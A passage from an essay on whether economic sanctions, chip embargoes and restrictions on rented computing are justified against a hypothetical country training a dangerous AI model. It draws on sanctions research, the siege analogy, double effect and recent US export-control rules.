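In May 1996 an American interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, about reports that half a million Iraqi children had died under sanctions. She answered that "we think the price is worth it", which she later regretted. The number was wrong, but she had not disputed it. A government willing to cause half a million deaths isn't excused because the real figure was much lower. A target government may also invent deaths to escape justified sanctions. The powers should therefore have independent researchers measure conditions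 in the target country before any sanctions begin, so that neither side can falsify the baseline.

### Whether sanctions work

Sanctions that harm civilians and achieve nothing have no defence, so their success rate matters. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 for the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990). They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By this test, 40 cases succeeded, about a third of the total.

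In "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He thought that force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes or otherwise not economic sanctions, and that three were too unclear to judge. This lowered the success rate to about 4%. Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, so whether they work without force is the wrong test. She has a point about foreign policy in general. But if the powers offer sanctions as an alternative to attacking N, Pape's question is the relevant one, because sanctions that work only under threat of attack are not much of an alternative.

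Neither rate covers threats that succeed before anyone imposes sanctions, so both understate how effective sanctions are. Both also concern attempts to change a government's mind. A chip embargo can succeed without doing that, because N can't train a large model without chips.

Whether a general embargo would prevent more deaths than it causes could depend on which of the two success rates is right. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions cause extra deaths equal to about 0.02% of the population a year, or 4,000 a year in a country of 20 million. Five years of average sanctions on N would therefore cause about 20,000 deaths. N's scientists estimate a 0.001% probability of catastrophe, which amounts to 82,000 expected deaths. Sanctions would avert about 28,500 of these at the success rate Hufbauer and colleagues found, more than they would cause, but only about 3,600 at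 Pape's rate.

If the powers' estimate of 1% is right, even Pape's success rate would leave a large net saving of lives. But all these calculations make sanctions look better than they are, because they assume that sanctions succeed in time. N's run takes two months, and most of the 115 cases lasted far longer. The death toll in N could also differ a good deal from the average. A country with good hospitals and few infant deaths would probably lose fewer people than the average target, but no country in the data faced joint sanctions from the United States and China outside the UN.

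### The comparison with siege

Joy Gordon argued in "A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy" (1999) that economic sanctions are a modern form of siege. An army surrounds a city, stops food from getting in and waits for the governor to surrender. The governor and his soldiers eat first. Infants, the old and the sick die early, though they have no say over when the city surrenders. The deaths that Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to sanctions follow this pattern, with 77% among children under 15 and people aged 60 to 80.

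Gordon concluded that general sanctions violate the rule that even a just war must spare civilians. The usual defence is the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act that causes a bad result if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good result, the bad result is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may know that some neighbours will die, but the raid would still succeed if they were all away that night. Bombing houses to break a nation's morale fails the condition about means, because it works by harming the people inside.

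General sanctions look more like the second raid when their purpose is to make people miserable enough to turn on their rulers. In April 1960 an American diplomat, Lester Mallory, recommended denying Cuba money and supplies to bring about "hunger, desperation and overthrow of government". His plan would have failed if Cubans had stayed well fed. If such officials want hardship and not death, as a defender may argue, the policy is somewhat less bad. But the deaths come from the shortages the policy is meant to cause, and the hardship also wrongs people who have done nothing to deserve it.

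Unlike Mallory's plan, a chip embargo does not depend on harming civilians. It would work just as well if N's hospitals found another way to help their patients, and the powers could be glad if they did.

The comparison with siege also has limits, because people under sanctions can often leave, smugglers get through, and the target government decides who goes short. Iraq's government was slow to agree to the programme that let it sell oil for food, and it shares the blame for the harm to civilians in the meantime. But its share of the blame doesn't excuse the states that imposed the sanctions, just as a governor's failure to share food doesn't excuse the general besieging his city.

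James Pattison defends some sanctions in *The Alternatives to War* (2018) by comparing them with a government's other options. Sanctions that hurt innocent people may be better than a war that kills more of them, or than doing nothing while a regime murders its citizens. He also thinks critics are too quick to treat objections to general embargoes as objections to every kind of sanction. This is a reasonable way to compare policies if it leaves out no realistic alternative. In N's case, the alternatives include inspections, a paid pause and an offer to buy out the run. If a payment would be better than an embargo, the embargo is not justified, even if it is better than bombing.

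### Exemptions and a way out

Nearly all sanctions now formally exempt food and medicine. In December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the Council's asset freezes. Such exemptions often fail because banks refuse lawful payments rather than risk a fine. American sanctions on Iran exempted medicine, yet Iranian importers struggled to find banks that would handle the payments. To work, an exemption needs a named bank with written permission to make the payments and an official who must answer a hospital's request within days.

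Sanctions are harder to apply to goods that have both civilian and prohibited uses. In the 1990s the committee that supervised the embargo on Iraq held up water-treatment equipment because parts of it might also have helped make weapons. AI chips raise the same difficulty, since a chip used to analyze medical scans can also be used to train a forbidden model. Supplying the scan analysis as a service, without the chips, avoids much of this difficulty.

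The target also needs to know what would end the sanctions. Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, the ban on Iraqi exports was to end once Iraq had disarmed. In March 1997 Albright, by then secretary of state, said she disagreed with countries that would lift sanctions in return for disarmament alone. After that, Saddam had little reason to disarm openly. The promise of relief must also be believable. Iran limited its nuclear programme under a 2015 agreement that lifted many sanctions, but the United States reimposed its own in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

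A fair condition for N would be that the chip embargo ends when inspectors can monitor the chips, whether or not N joins the coalition.

### American chip controls

The closest existing case is the American export controls on advanced chips, though safety is only part of their purpose. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of these chips to China. The aim, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, was to stop China from using them to help modernise its armed forces. A year later the bureau closed gaps in the rules and extended the licensing requirements to more than 40 countries.

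In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that came closer to a safety regime. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted safety and security conditions. But it sorted countries by their relationship with Washington. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could buy chips without a licence, while many other countries faced a cap. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not on the list. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

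In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text was that a chip's total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, so China may buy more whenever Americans do. This makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead but little sense as a limit on danger, because more American purchases do not make a chip in an uninspected Chinese data centre any safer.

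The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that companies rent. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

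National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies even to chips that a foreign data centre installed long ago. The American government is therefore controlling what foreigners do with their own property. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether American law gives the agency all the power it claims, since a bill that would have granted that power had not passed.

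The rule exempts computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos to customers, an exception that is hard to explain on grounds of safety or humanity. WilmerHale mentions no similar exception for medicine, so a large hospital company in one of the 22 countries might need a licence to run a diagnostic model on as many chips as a shopping site could use freely. At the same time, BIS dropped its unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although a stolen or misused model could be as dangerous as the chips that trained it.

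BIS describes its mission as including "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A government may legitimately keep its rivals' armies from getting stronger, so a strategic motive doesn't make a control wrong. But N would have good reason to ask which motive explains each part of a control, because only the parts that reduce danger to everyone support a claim to act for everyone.

China, the other prospective enforcer, is the main target. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. Three days after American officials announced it, President Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. As of early December 2026, then, the two powers had no joint embargo to evaluate.

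### The cost of losing AI services

A country without advanced chips can lose medical services as well as the chance to train large models. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those working without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Suppose a hospital in N had relied on such a system for years and cut its staff to match. If the service stopped overnight, the remaining radiologists would face almost 80% more reading, and some women would wait too long for a diagnosis.

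This harm is mostly avoidable. A program that reads scans needs very little computing power compared with a training run, so N could keep running it on a few chips of its own. N's hospitals could also keep using larger foreign models over the internet, because sending questions to a model does not give N the hardware to train a new one. If the powers fear that N would use millions of answers to train a rival model, they could limit the number of questions to what hospitals plausibly need.

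Other losses are harder to replace. N's companies would become less productive than their competitors, its universities would lose researchers, and its banks might have weaker defences against AI-assisted fraud. These harms aren't comparable to hunger today, but the same embargo will do more harm each year if societies come to depend on AI as they now depend on electricity. The powers therefore can't rely on their original justification to keep it in place.

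### From chips to general trade

Refusing to supply N with advanced chips is the easiest measure to defend. It directly denies N the hardware it would need to pose the danger, and few people would die as a result if N's hospitals keep the services they use. Unlike the draft agreement's restrictions, the refusal should cover only chips that matter for large-scale training and should lapse unless other states vote to renew it.

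Cutting off rented computing power is justified on the same grounds, but the American threshold would be a poor model. About 750 chips could finish N's run in under three months, so a limit at that level would not stop it, yet it would catch a health service using 800 chips to run existing models. The powers should ask cloud companies to refuse large unsupervised training runs and keep serving hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses. A company that can't tell these uses apart could require an inspector's approval for the largest jobs. Customers should get several months' notice before a service ends, unless it is being used for the dangerous run.

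Financial measures can be narrow or very broad. The powers could freeze payments for the forbidden data centre and its suppliers, provided the suppliers could challenge the decision. Cutting all of N's banks off from the dollar would need the same justification as a general embargo, because N would then struggle to pay for insulin and wheat even if nobody had banned their sale.

A general embargo on N would very rarely be justified. It would work, if at all, by making N's people suffer until their government gave in. If N is a democracy, some of its voters share responsibility for what their government does, but many adults will have voted against the run, and about half of those who die from sanctions are too young for school. If N is a dictatorship, its people have even less power to stop the run and no responsibility for it.

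Article XII of the draft agreement requires trade restrictions before military attack, which implies that they are always milder. On the figures used here, five years of a general embargo would kill about 20,000 people, compared with 200 for an attack that stayed limited. This difference is a reason to rank measures by the harm they are likely to do, and to stop well before a general embargo even when narrower measures have failed. It does not justify bombing N sooner, because an attack kills people by design and may start a war.
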